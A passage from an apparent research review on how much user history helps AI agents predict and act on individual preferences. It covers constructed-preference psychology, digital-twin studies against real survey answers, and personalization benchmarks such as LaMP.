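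### Remembering facts and predicting a person

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) similarly distinguishes recalling facts about people from capturing how they interpret them. Gulaya split the autobiographies of 14 historical figures in half. From the first half of each book, a program wrote a "Behavioral Specification", a profile of about 5,000 words on how the person tends to reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the person would respond to situations from the second half, and five language models scored the predictions from 1 to 5 against what the person had written.

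For the nine people the model had the least information about beforehand, the profile alone raised the average score by 0.68 points, compared with 0.91 for the whole first half of the book. The profile thus gave 75% of the improvement with about 4% of the text. It helped most on questions that called for interpretation, but could worsen answers to plain factual questions.

The scoring favours the profile because a refusal earns 1 point and a wrong prediction earns 2, so a model can gain a point by guessing wrongly instead of declining to answer. Profiles combined with all the extracted facts cut the share of hedged answers from 41.2% to 0.4%, so scores may have improved partly because the model was more willing to guess. When an agent is about to send an email in a user's name, a confident wrong guess is worse than a refusal. The improvement also wasn't entirely specific to the person. Across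 the 14 subjects, the right profile raised scores by 0.35, while a randomly assigned other person's profile raised them by 0.15. Gulaya works at Base Layer, whose pipeline wrote the profiles.

Gulaya also found, as a side result, that when two memory systems were given the same pool of facts and the same question, the ten facts each retrieved overlapped by only about 8% on average. Two users with the same amount of data on file could therefore get quite different service from different products.

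### Preferences people build while choosing

In the cases so far, the user has wanted something definite that was hard to get at. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes two decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences in the process of stating them. The article opens with an old joke in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third insists that "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic reads the evidence as suggesting that preferences, like the third umpire's pitches, often don't exist until someone has to state them.

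In the central experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

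The likely explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. When later researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The effect also appears without gambling. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

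This is a problem for Krier's personal advocate, because the bargaining example assumed that each principal has a single smallest acceptable payment, *v*. If one agent learned a principal's tastes from her choices and another from prices she had named, both could have accurate records and still arrive at different values of *v*. Such differences may also be one reason simulations of real individuals predict their economic choices weakly.

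The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the reversals, but the result survived all 13 of their objections. Other researchers did eventually eliminate reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That suggests preferences are firmest where people choose often and feel the consequences. Someone's usual coffee order is probably stable, but a first choice of pension or care home is more likely to shift, as choices did in the casino. *The Construction of Preference*, a 2006 book by Lichtenstein and Slovic, adds that time pressure, framing and the complexity of the task sway decisions.

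In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) tested whether preferences that form during a decision last after it. They asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as an 18- or 35-minute commute and a private office or a cubicle. The students then chose between two offers, each with two good points and two bad ones, and rated the features again. By then their ratings had shifted to favour the job they had picked, with its good points rated better and its bad points less bad. A week later, the ratings were back where they had started. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes.

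A log of past choices therefore records people at an untypical moment. An agent that sees someone take a job with a long commute and concludes that she doesn't mind commuting has mistaken a temporary state for a lasting taste. The students' ratings did return to fairly stable views about commutes and cubicles, which a record could hold. But hard decisions tend to depend on how people trade such features off, and the students' trade-offs were less settled. When asked how much weight each feature deserved, on a scale from 0 to 8, they lowered the weight of their chosen job's weak points from 5.7 to 4.57, and a week later the figure was still only 4.75. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that people have lasting likes and dislikes and work out the trade-offs when they have to.

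### Shoppers who can't answer the question yet

An agent's natural response to uncertainty is to ask, which works only if the user has an answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, model shoppers who often don't. Their model, CoPref, sorts the features of a product by the help a shopper needs before she can have a view:

- **Search features**, such as price or size, need only a question.
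- **Experience features** need examples, because she knows what she likes when she sees it.
- **Credence features** need an explanation. Few people have a view on viscose versus lyocell until someone tells them the difference.

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. In a study of 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, everyone asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written answer counted, so these figures don't show whether the preferences lasted or whether the person would have liked the sweater.

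Saracay and colleagues then built a test called CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is modelled on a real customer, and the right item is the last thing that customer bought or rated highly. A shopper starts out aware of only a few of her preferences and becomes aware of others when the agent gives the right kind of help. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences she is aware of by then. The score is how often shoppers pick the right item.

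| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Stronger models have come out since, so the reasons for failure matter more than the scores. The better models struggled more with learning preferences than with searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given every preference at the start, compared with an average of 27.6% in the test itself. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features.

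When Saracay and colleagues also gave two of the models the shopper's past ratings, GPT-4.1 mini's average fell from 36% to 24%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 19% to 13%. The ratings should have helped, because the researchers had used each shopper's history to decide which features she could answer questions about. The shoppers also ended up aware of fewer of their own preferences. In clothing, the share fell from 54% to 37% with GPT-4.1 mini, possibly because an agent that has data on the shopper does less to elicit her preferences. Forcing the agents to describe each example in full raised the two averages to 46% and 30%.

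CoShop is easier than real life in that each shopper has a correct item from the start, and the conversation only makes her aware of preferences that were already fixed. Once aware of a preference, she never forgets or revises it, unlike the students choosing between jobs. The test covers people who lack knowledge, but not people whose preferences could have gone either way. Those people may have no correct item, and the agent's choice of examples helps decide what they end up wanting.

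### What a longer history could fix

The taxi example from the statistical theory can show how these problems combine. Suppose the arrival time Ana wants on a given day is her usual taste plus an amount that she settles only on that day, with variance *E*. The expected squared error in predicting her choice is then

error = *TS*/(*S* + *nT*) + *E*

A longer history reduces only the first term. With the earlier numbers, that term is 0.5 after four trips and 0.1 after 36. If *E* is 1, the totals are 1.5 and 1.1. The user with 36 trips is still better off by 0.4, but her agent is often wrong too. Having only four trips on record now means about a third more error, rather than five times as much.

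Part of *E* is circumstance, like the child's fever. An agent can learn about that from today's messages or by asking, and a new user can answer as well as a long-time one. The rest is a decision Ana hasn't made yet, so more data about her won't supply it, and the same limit applies to every user's agent.

The first term covers stable tastes, and here it matters whether the user can describe them. If she can, a paragraph from her may close the gap between users with little effort. If she can't, the agent has to learn from her behaviour or her reactions to examples. Data-sparse users therefore probably lose the most on tacit tastes, because they can't make up for the missing data by explaining what they like. The evidence that agents can learn such tastes by watching is still limited, since it comes from a few days of screenshots and a couple of dozen people.

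People may also differ in how much of what they want is unsettled. If repetition and feedback make preferences firmer, people who have made a kind of decision many times will tend to have both a longer record of it and a clearer idea of what they want. First-timers have neither, so someone choosing a nursing home for a parent may be starting from almost nothing even if she has given her agent 15 years of email.

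## Tests of simulated individuals against real people

Researchers can test directly whether a model predicts someone better when it has more data about her. They simulate a real person twice, once from a few facts and once from much more data, ask both simulations the same questions, and compare the results with her own answers. Such a simulation is called a digital twin, a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person would. In most studies, researchers put the person's data into the prompt instead of training the model, and hold back her answers to the test questions.

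These studies compare predictions about the same people made with little data and with a lot, so a difference in accuracy must come from the data and not from differences between the kinds of people who have more or less data on file. This makes them the cleanest evidence on whether more data improves prediction.

### Two ways to score a twin

The simplest score is the share of questions on which the twin picks exactly the person's answer. For answers on a scale, researchers usually give partial credit:

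closeness = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the closeness is 0.83. High scores are easy to get on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly across the scale, a twin that always chose the middle would score 0.75 on average.

Rank-order correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order on a question. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that have only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with much more data might answer 3 and 5. Every guess is still off by one point, but the twins now show who feels less in control. In the actual data for this question, the extra information raised the correlation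 from 0.11 to 0.56 but closeness only from 0.89 to 0.91.

Correlation often improves more than closeness because a predictor whose correlation with the truth is *r* can reduce the expected squared error by at most a fraction *r*², compared with guessing the average for everyone. A correlation of 0.2 removes at most 4% of the error, and a correlation of 0.6 removes at most 36%. Twins can therefore get noticeably better at ranking people while their guesses about each person hardly improve.

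An agent that acts for one user mostly needs its predictions to be close to that user's actual preferences. If Ana's agent knows that she likes to reach the airport earlier than most people but gets the time wrong, it still serves her badly. Ranking people's preferences correctly matters more when agents bargain with each other, because the diesel truck in Krier's example should avoid the street where people mind it most.

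Both scores need a benchmark, because people don't always repeat their own answers. Researchers ask participants the same questions again, usually two weeks later, and measure test-retest agreement. This is a good benchmark, but a twin can score above it. Suppose each answer is a stable view plus random noise on the day. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.76, a twin that reproduced the stable views exactly would correlate with either set at √0.76, or about 0.87, because only one side of the comparison would be noisy.

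### Two hours of conversation

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults for a voice interview of about two hours. An AI interviewer asked about their lives and their views on social issues, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

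In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant, using several sets of data. The demographic prompt contained only age, gender, race and politics. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that more or less repeated interview questions, which left 150.

| | Same guess for everyone | Demographics | Interview | Interview and surveys | Person, two weeks later |
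| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social survey, exact matches | 59.3% | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality, average error on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On the social survey, predictions from demographics were only about one point better than always choosing the sample's most common answer. The interview closed almost half of the gap between demographics and the participants' own consistency, and the interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of it.

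The 85% figure that other papers often cite for this study comes from an earlier version, which used GPT-4o and divided the twins' accuracy by the participants' own consistency. Dividing this way makes any twin look more accurate. By the current figures, choosing the most common answer to each question would score about 75% on this measure.

Park and colleagues trained a smaller open-weight model on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. This is close to what a company with many users might do to make up for having little data about one of them. The model matched 75.2% of a new person's answers when it had their interview and survey data, but 62.2% when it had only their demographics. Learning from hundreds of other people therefore did little to help when the model had almost no data about the person.

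The correlation for personality also rose with more data, from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with interviews and surveys, against 0.95 for the retest. The 0.73 overstates how well demographics predict an individual's personality, because Park and colleagues calculate the correlation across each person's five traits. People tend to score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so predicting a typical person's scores for everyone gets much of the pattern right. Indeed, when measured by average error, demographics did no better than giving everyone the sample's average.

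In the games, more data didn't help. The small differences in error could be due to chance, and the twins' choices tracked individuals' choices slightly less well when the twins were given surveys than when they were given demographics. The twins played too much like people who only want to maximize their earnings, and extra data didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how people act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

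### How much of the interview was necessary

Park and colleagues also deleted a random 80% of each transcript, which left roughly 1,300 words. Accuracy on the social survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview gave about three quarters of the improvement over using demographics. For personality, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

This suggests that a new user could gain most of a long-standing user's advantage quite quickly. However, a random fifth of a two-hour interview contains fragments from every part of the conversation, while a 24-minute interview might cover only childhood.

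What people say in the first few minutes also matters. Each participant wrote a short paragraph about themselves, as they might for a stranger. Twins given only this paragraph scored 59.7%, no better than twins given demographics. It is hard to infer someone's views on banks or gun permits from learning that she likes nature and loves her family. Free text helped in the simulated market for contractors because customers described the job they wanted done.

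To find out why the interviews helped, the researchers had a model read 200 transcripts and look for the answer to each survey question. The transcripts stated the answer to about 10% of the questions and implied it for another 31%. For example, one person said "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which implied that she had no supervisor at work. On the remaining questions, the twins built from interviews still beat those built from demographics by five points, so the model was also using less obvious information. For the games, the transcripts gave a basis for predicting the person's choice in only 5.5% of cases.

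Twins built from interviews and surveys also had a smaller lead over those built from demographics when Park and colleagues scored them against the answers participants gave two weeks later. The lead fell from 12.4 points to 10.4. Some of the extra accuracy probably came from moods or interpretations of a question that didn't last beyond the first sitting. An agent has to predict what its user will want later, so the smaller lead is more relevant.

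Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers designed the study and collected its data before the company existed.

### Five hundred answers that barely helped

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset for the same purpose. Over four sessions totalling about two and a half hours, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions, including personality scales, intelligence tests, economic choices and classic experiments on biased reasoning. On questions held back from the simulated twins, their answers were on average 71.7% close to the participants' real answers, compared with 81.7% when participants answered the same questions again and 59.2% for random guessing. The study had no twins built from demographics alone, so these figures don't show how much the long questionnaire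 contributed.

Peng and colleagues made that comparison by inviting the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and measuring 164 outcomes. Giving the simulations detailed data about each person made almost no difference to how closely the simulated answers matched the real ones.

| What the twin had | Closeness | Rank-order correlation |
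| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Demographics and all other answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation clearly improved between the last two rows, while the 0.002 difference in closeness could be due to chance. These results are consistent because, if people's answers follow a normal distribution, a rise in correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 should reduce the average error by only about 1%, even when the twins use the information as well as possible. That would raise closeness from 0.746 to about 0.748.

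*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that, across 133 questions from these studies, the twins' biggest errors were largely on the same questions as those of a predictor given only each question's average answer. Some overlap is expected with any predictor, because answers are harder to guess on questions that divide people.

Some of the remaining error also comes from the people. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) finds that, on 68 questions from Toubia and colleagues' dataset, twins did worse on the questions that people answered less consistently, with a correlation of 0.62. This is consistent with people working out some of their answers only when asked.

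### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from the people they represented:

1. They were too alike. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's.
2. They were stereotyped. Twins with the full file answered more like twins with only demographics than like the real people.
3. They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics.
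4. They had an ideological slant. For example, they trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and they were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
5. They were too rational and knew too much. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, whatever the person knew.

The first two are less serious for an agent than they sound. A researcher who wants a realistic sample needs twins that vary as much as people do, but an agent needs the best guess about one person, and shrinkage makes best guesses vary less than people do. When the file contains little that is relevant to a question, a good guess will also stay close to the average for similar people. So a small distance between the full twin and the demographic twin could mean either that the model did not use the file or that the file contained nothing useful.

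Peng and colleagues have evidence that the file was part of the problem. They trained a separate conventional statistical model for each question, using other participants' files and their answers to that question. Even with data from 650 participants, the models' predictions for new people had a correlation below 0.29 with those people's actual answers. Here too, the full file brought predictions only slightly closer to the actual answers than demographics did. Five hundred answers about personality and reasoning apparently don't help much in predicting what someone thinks of a hiring algorithm.

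Stronger evidence of stereotyping comes from Europe. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built twins of 14,000 people in 28 countries from their background and personal values, then compared the twins' answers to 15 attitude questions with the people's own. The profiles explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. They produced 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Both models greatly exaggerated the loose association between people's profiles and their attitudes.

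This made them less accurate. The best possible use of the profiles would have given a correlation of 0.44 with people's actual answers, and the two models reached 0.26 and 0.28. An agent with the same fault would infer too much from the few facts it had about a new user. If those facts were that she was religious and lived in a village, for instance, it would predict her politics with too much confidence.

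Rich data seem to reduce this problem when they are relevant. Park and colleagues checked whether their twins agreed more often with the real person or with the demographic prediction for that person. Twins given only the self-written paragraph agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points, while twins given interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points.

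Accuracy was also generally less equal between groups when the simulations had less data. With only demographic data on each person, accuracy on the social survey differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education, and by 7.9 points between political groups. With interviews and surveys, these gaps fell to 2.7 and 5.2 points, no larger than the differences in how consistently those groups answered. However, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews on their own widened the gap by race.

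### A German panel at five depths

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, varied the amount of data more finely. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984 about work, income, housing, health and much else. For 500 people, they started with 38 demographic facts and added 728 other answers in four equal steps. They then tested the twins on 183 questions held back from the same survey, with partial credit for near misses. These are the results for Qwen 3, one of three open-weight models, in the setup where it ranked people best:

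| Data in the prompt | Accuracy | Rank-order correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 demographic facts | 71.7% | 0.30 |
| and 182 other answers | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| and 364 other answers | 73.5% | 0.47 |
| and 546 other answers | 75.3% | 0.57 |
| and 728 other answers | 76.7% | 0.59 |

Averaged over all models and setups, accuracy rose by 5.2 points from the smallest file to the largest, and the correlation rose by 0.22. Most of the improvement came in the middle two steps. The last step added about one point of accuracy and almost nothing to the correlation.

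The first 182 answers didn't improve average accuracy, though, and in one of Gemma 4's setups they reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 70.5%. In the error formula, by contrast, the earliest records help most. But the formula counts only relevant records, and a quarter of a broad survey may contain few answers relevant to any particular question. Kinzinger and Hartmann added the most varied questions first, expecting them to be the most informative, but adding questions in random order worked just as well.

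They also divided the test questions into three groups by how well Qwen 3 answered them with no information about the person. Between the smallest file and the largest, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the hardest questions and 2.2 points on the easiest. More data helped most on questions where people's answers often differed from the model's default, and perhaps from the most common answer.

This result resembles the theoretical prediction that unusual people gain most from a long history, but it doesn't quite test that prediction, because Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted questions rather than people. A person with ordinary tastes can still give an uncommon answer to a divisive question. The easy questions also had less room for improvement, since accuracy on them was already 88% with demographics.

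In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models Facebook users' posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each user would. As the theory predicts, the models did better for people near the middle of each trait than for people at the extremes. For people at the extremes, the models often stayed close to central values, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. Longer post histories didn't reliably improve the results for these people or anyone else. The study used GPT-4 and other models of its time, and current ones may get more out of the same posts.

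The form of the data also mattered. With the most data about each person, all the German twins were more accurate when the prompt contained the person's original answers rather than a written summary, by as much as 9.8 points for one model. The summaries lost detail. For example, a person who chose the lowest of several options for how annoyed she gets at interruptions was described as someone who "does not react annoyed". Summarizing lowered the score much less in Park and colleagues' study, where bullet points from the interviews scored 68.7%, compared with 69.4% for the full transcripts. An agent that keeps only brief notes about its user may therefore lose some of the information in a long history, especially about how strongly the user feels.

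### Why the studies seem to disagree

Rich data improved on demographics by 0.2 points of closeness in Peng and colleagues' studies, about five points of accuracy in Germany, and 12 points in Park and colleagues' social survey. The improvements differ partly because the studies scored answers differently. Exact matching counts a near miss as wrong, so improvements look larger. Dividing the average error in Park and colleagues' personality results by the length of the personality scale makes them comparable with Peng and colleagues' results. Closeness then rises from about 84% to 88%, a smaller improvement than 12 points but still far more than 0.2.

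The correlations are even harder to compare. Park and colleagues' 0.86 for personality measures how well a twin reproduces the pattern of one person's traits, while Peng and colleagues' 0.197 measures how well twins rank different people on one question. Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. The within-person correlations were consistently higher, and most of the between-person correlations were below 0.30.

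Better models probably explain little of the difference. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5, but they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All of them performed only modestly. Kinzinger and Hartmann used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor and still got correlations up to three times as high.

The most convincing explanation is how closely the data relate to the test questions. In the German panel, Kinzinger and Hartmann split one survey at random, so a twin might have to guess one fact about someone's job or home from several others. In Park and colleagues' interviews, participants stated or implied about four in ten of their survey answers. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, and their data on each person were mostly personality scales and reasoning tests. Kinzinger and Hartmann similarly suggest that each answer in the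 panel is more informative about the individual.

The same pattern appears within single studies, where the people and the models stay the same. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions of attitudes, which people had talked about, but not of behavior in the games, which hadn't come up. Across the 150 survey questions, interviews did best relative to surveys on questions that more people had answered outright in their interviews. In Zhang and Ma's tests, answers selected for their relevance to personality predicted it nearly as well as the full file, and occasionally better.

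*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kim and Lee trained a language model on the General Social Survey. The model did well at predicting how individuals would have answered questions they had skipped, but less well on questions the survey had never asked.

More data therefore improves prediction, but the gain depends on how much of the data concerns the decision at hand. A user whose agent holds a lot of data about her has an advantage when the agent faces a question like those it has seen her answer, but on a new kind of question that data may predict her answer little better than her age and postcode would.

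The quality of the data also matters. Nearly all these twins used answers that people had deliberately given to clear questions from researchers who paid them. A personal agent has some data like that, but mostly it has emails, receipts and browsing history. The posts Di Cursi and colleagues studied are closer to what an agent mostly has, and adding more text from them didn't steadily reduce error.

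### From answering for someone to acting for her

A survey tests only the hardest part of an agent's job, because the twin gets no instruction from the person. Most users do tell their agent what they want, and carrying out the request may take little personal data, as when Ana asks for the cheapest flight. The gap between data-rich and data-sparse users is therefore likely to be smaller on explicit errands than in these tests. It is likely to be closest to the survey results when an agent acts on its own initiative or has to fill in what the user left out.

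Survey scores also count all mistakes equally, or weight them by how far they fall from the real answer on a scale. Wrongly guessing whether someone wants to sell her shares could cost her a lot of money, while wrongly guessing her confidence in banks does her no harm. A twin also has to answer every question, whereas an agent can stop and ask the user.

The economic games were the closest test of acting for someone, since participants' choices affected how much real money they and others received. More data made no difference in these games, so an agent that has learned someone's opinions may not be able to spend her money as she would. But the games were unusual situations that the interviews did not cover, and a record of how someone had shared money before might have predicted her choices much better.

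Even a twin that predicts someone perfectly might not serve her well. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those affected, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine but only 4% of the twins did, so the twins predicted many people wrongly. An agent that accepted the vaccine for nearly everyone would override many users' choices, but some of those users might change their minds after going through the numbers. The survey didn't record what they would have chosen after more thought, so it can't show which of them the agent would have served badly.

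## Tests that vary how much history an assistant sees

People ask assistants to write, sort or choose things more often than to answer surveys for them, and personalization benchmarks test whether a model does these tasks as a particular person would. Researchers collect things the person has written, rated or chosen, give the model some of them, and compare its output with the rest. By giving the model more or less of this history, they can also measure how much extra records help.

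### How the benchmarks work

Most of the recent studies use LaMP, a set of seven tasks that Alireza Salemi and colleagues published in 2024. In one task, the model reads a description of a film and picks, from a list of 15 tags, the one a particular user gave it. In others, it predicts a reviewer's star rating from the text of a product review, or writes a headline for a news article as the journalist would. *MoF* (Park, 2026) presents a system that tags the same film "based on a book" for one user and "comedy" for another, because their earlier tags suggest those choices.

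Tags and star ratings are easy to score. For headlines, researchers use ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches the headline the person wrote. ROUGE is crude because two good headlines for the same article may share few words. A related benchmark, LaMP-QA, asks for long answers and has no correct text to compare them with. Instead, a language model judges whether each answer covers what mattered to the person who asked.

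In all of these tasks except LaMP-QA, a model scores higher for doing what the person did, even though a journalist, for example, might well prefer the model's headline to her own.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, describe the main ways of using a history:

- **Retrieval** finds the past records most similar to the request and puts them in the prompt.
- **A written profile** summarizes the history in ordinary language, and the summary goes in the prompt.
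- **Per-user weights** are numbers that the system learns for one person and that change how a shared model behaves for that person. One method, OPPU, stores about 4.2 million of them per user.

### How much the history adds

Researchers usually train the model on other users' records first, and much of the improvement comes from this step. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, used Llama 2, an old and fairly small model, to sort news articles into 15 categories as particular users had. It got 35.5% right with no training, 78.3% after training on other users' records, and 82.2% with the best personalized method. For film tags, its accuracy was 3.2%, 47.0% and 64.5%. Part of the gain from training on other users' records probably comes from learning the answer format, since 3.2% is worse than picking one of the 15 tags at random.

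Personal history therefore added about four points for news and more than 17 for films. People probably agree more about whether an article is about sport than about which tag best fits a film. In terms of the taxi example, the variation between people, *T*, is larger for films, so knowing nothing about a user hurts an agent's performance more there.

### From one record to all of them

Sui and colleagues also tested each method with only the earliest few of a user's records. This table gives the percentage of news articles sorted correctly for 49 users, who had an average of 220 records each.

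| Method | 1 record | 4 | 16 | 32 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No personalization | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| PerFit (per-user weights) | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| Retrieval | 75.0 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| OPPU (per-user weights) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| LINEUP | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 |

The paper's own system, LINEUP, does nearly as well with one record per person as with all of them. It learns 32 building blocks from other users, combines four of them to suit the person's history and the request, and then fits eight numbers to the person. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the right blocks. In film tagging, removing the eight personal numbers lowered accuracy only from 64.5% to 63.4%, while limiting each user to randomly chosen blocks lowered it to 49.7%. A short history can therefore be enough to serve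 someone well if their tastes resemble a pattern the system has already learned. These averages don't show how well LINEUP serves people who fit none of the patterns.

PerFit was less accurate than the unpersonalized model even with 32 records, and retrieval became more accurate than that model only at 32. New users of such systems would therefore be better off without personalization. For the same people and the same articles, the difference between one record and a full history was 13.9 points with PerFit and 1.6 with LINEUP. So the gap between users with a lot of data and users with little depends heavily on how the product uses their data.

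Accuracy also understates the value of a long history. Macro-F1, another score from the same test, gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The unpersonalized model scored 0.536 on macro-F1, while LINEUP scored 0.560 with one record and 0.621 with all of them. One record gave 59% of the total gain in accuracy but only 28% of the gain in macro-F1. Rare categories aren't the same as unusual users, but the result is similar to the example of the airport bus that suits only one traveller in 44.

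This test may overstate the benefit of the first record, because LINEUP's shared blocks had extra training that the unpersonalized model lacked, and there is no score for LINEUP with an empty history. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) has the same problem. It reports a large gain from zero records to one and smaller gains after that, but the first step also turns on the whole personalization system.

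For headlines, the length of the history hardly mattered for most methods. LINEUP's ROUGE score was 0.219 with one past headline and 0.222 with all of them, compared with 0.186 for the unpersonalized model. Only MTA, which starts from weights learned for other users, gained much from a full history, rising from 0.197 to 0.218.

### Why the curves disagree

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *PersonaFactor*, which tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the LaMP-QA benchmark. Scores rose quickly with the first few records, then levelled off, with small dips as the history grew. Overall, the model scored 0.327 without history, 0.416 with retrieval, and 0.442 with the PersonaFactor method, which picks out the aspects of personalization that matter for each request, such as respecting the user's practical constraints. Su and colleagues suggest that the dips came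 from irrelevant or conflicting preferences in the longer histories.

Park's system predicted star ratings best when it used about the 128 most recent interactions, and longer histories didn't help. The system used these interactions to form a general picture of the user, while the prompt itself contained only four past reviews. Park also tried plain retrieval with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 users and varied the number of reviews in the prompt. The average error was 0.52 stars with no reviews, 0.68 with one, 0.52 with two and 0.45 with four. A single review made the predictions worse, perhaps because the model took one rating as typical of the person. In a smaller test with the newer GPT-4o mini, the error was 0.32 with no reviews and 0.33 with four, so adding reviews didn't improve the predictions.

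Cao and colleagues found that their system, TAP-PER, performed better on film tags and academic paper titles when it used the full history than when the history was first filtered by keyword to between 10 and 50 records. TAP-PER learns how much weight to give each record for each request, and it discounts older records. Removing this discount lowered accuracy on film tags from 75.1% to 71.4%.

*Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy fell as more raw history went into the prompt. The model had to recognize which films, books or beauty products a user would choose. Turning the history into a structured profile made accuracy much less sensitive to the history's length.

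These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied different things. Cao and colleagues compared a full history with a keyword search of it, while Park compared recent history with older and longer history. A "full" history also varies in size. In Sui and colleagues' version of the film-tagging data, the average user has only 56 records, far fewer than the 128 that worked best for Park. When Sui and colleagues shortened a history, they kept the earliest records, so going from 32 records to all of them also added the most recent ones. Some of the improvement from that step may come from newer data rather than more data.

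The systems probably differ most in how well they judge which records are useful. TAP-PER learns what to ignore, whereas a model given raw records has to work out which ones matter as it reads them. A plateau at 128 records therefore doesn't show that the later records are useless, since a better system might get more from them. If so, progress in using long histories could widen the gap between users, while progress like LINEUP's narrows it.

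### A clear request

A user's request can contain information that the history lacks. In *APeB*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test from 5,648 shopping sessions on a video platform. The model gets a shopper's search, her history (about 187 interactions on average) and the products she looked at, and has to pick the one she bought. Shoppers often start with a vague search such as "campus ootd", meaning an outfit for college, and end with a specific one such as "oversized long-sleeve".

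Language models did much better than UniSAR, a conventional product-search system, when they were given the shopper's final search. When they were given the vague first search instead and had to choose among products the shopper had seriously considered, they did no better than UniSAR. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor use of the shopper's history. The shoppers had plenty of data on file, but it helped the models less than a few specific search terms did.

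This suggests that a new user who can say exactly what she wants may be served better than a long-standing user who can't. But these shoppers typed the specific search only after looking around, and some probably worked out what they wanted along the way. An agent that acts on the first message acts before the user has had that chance.

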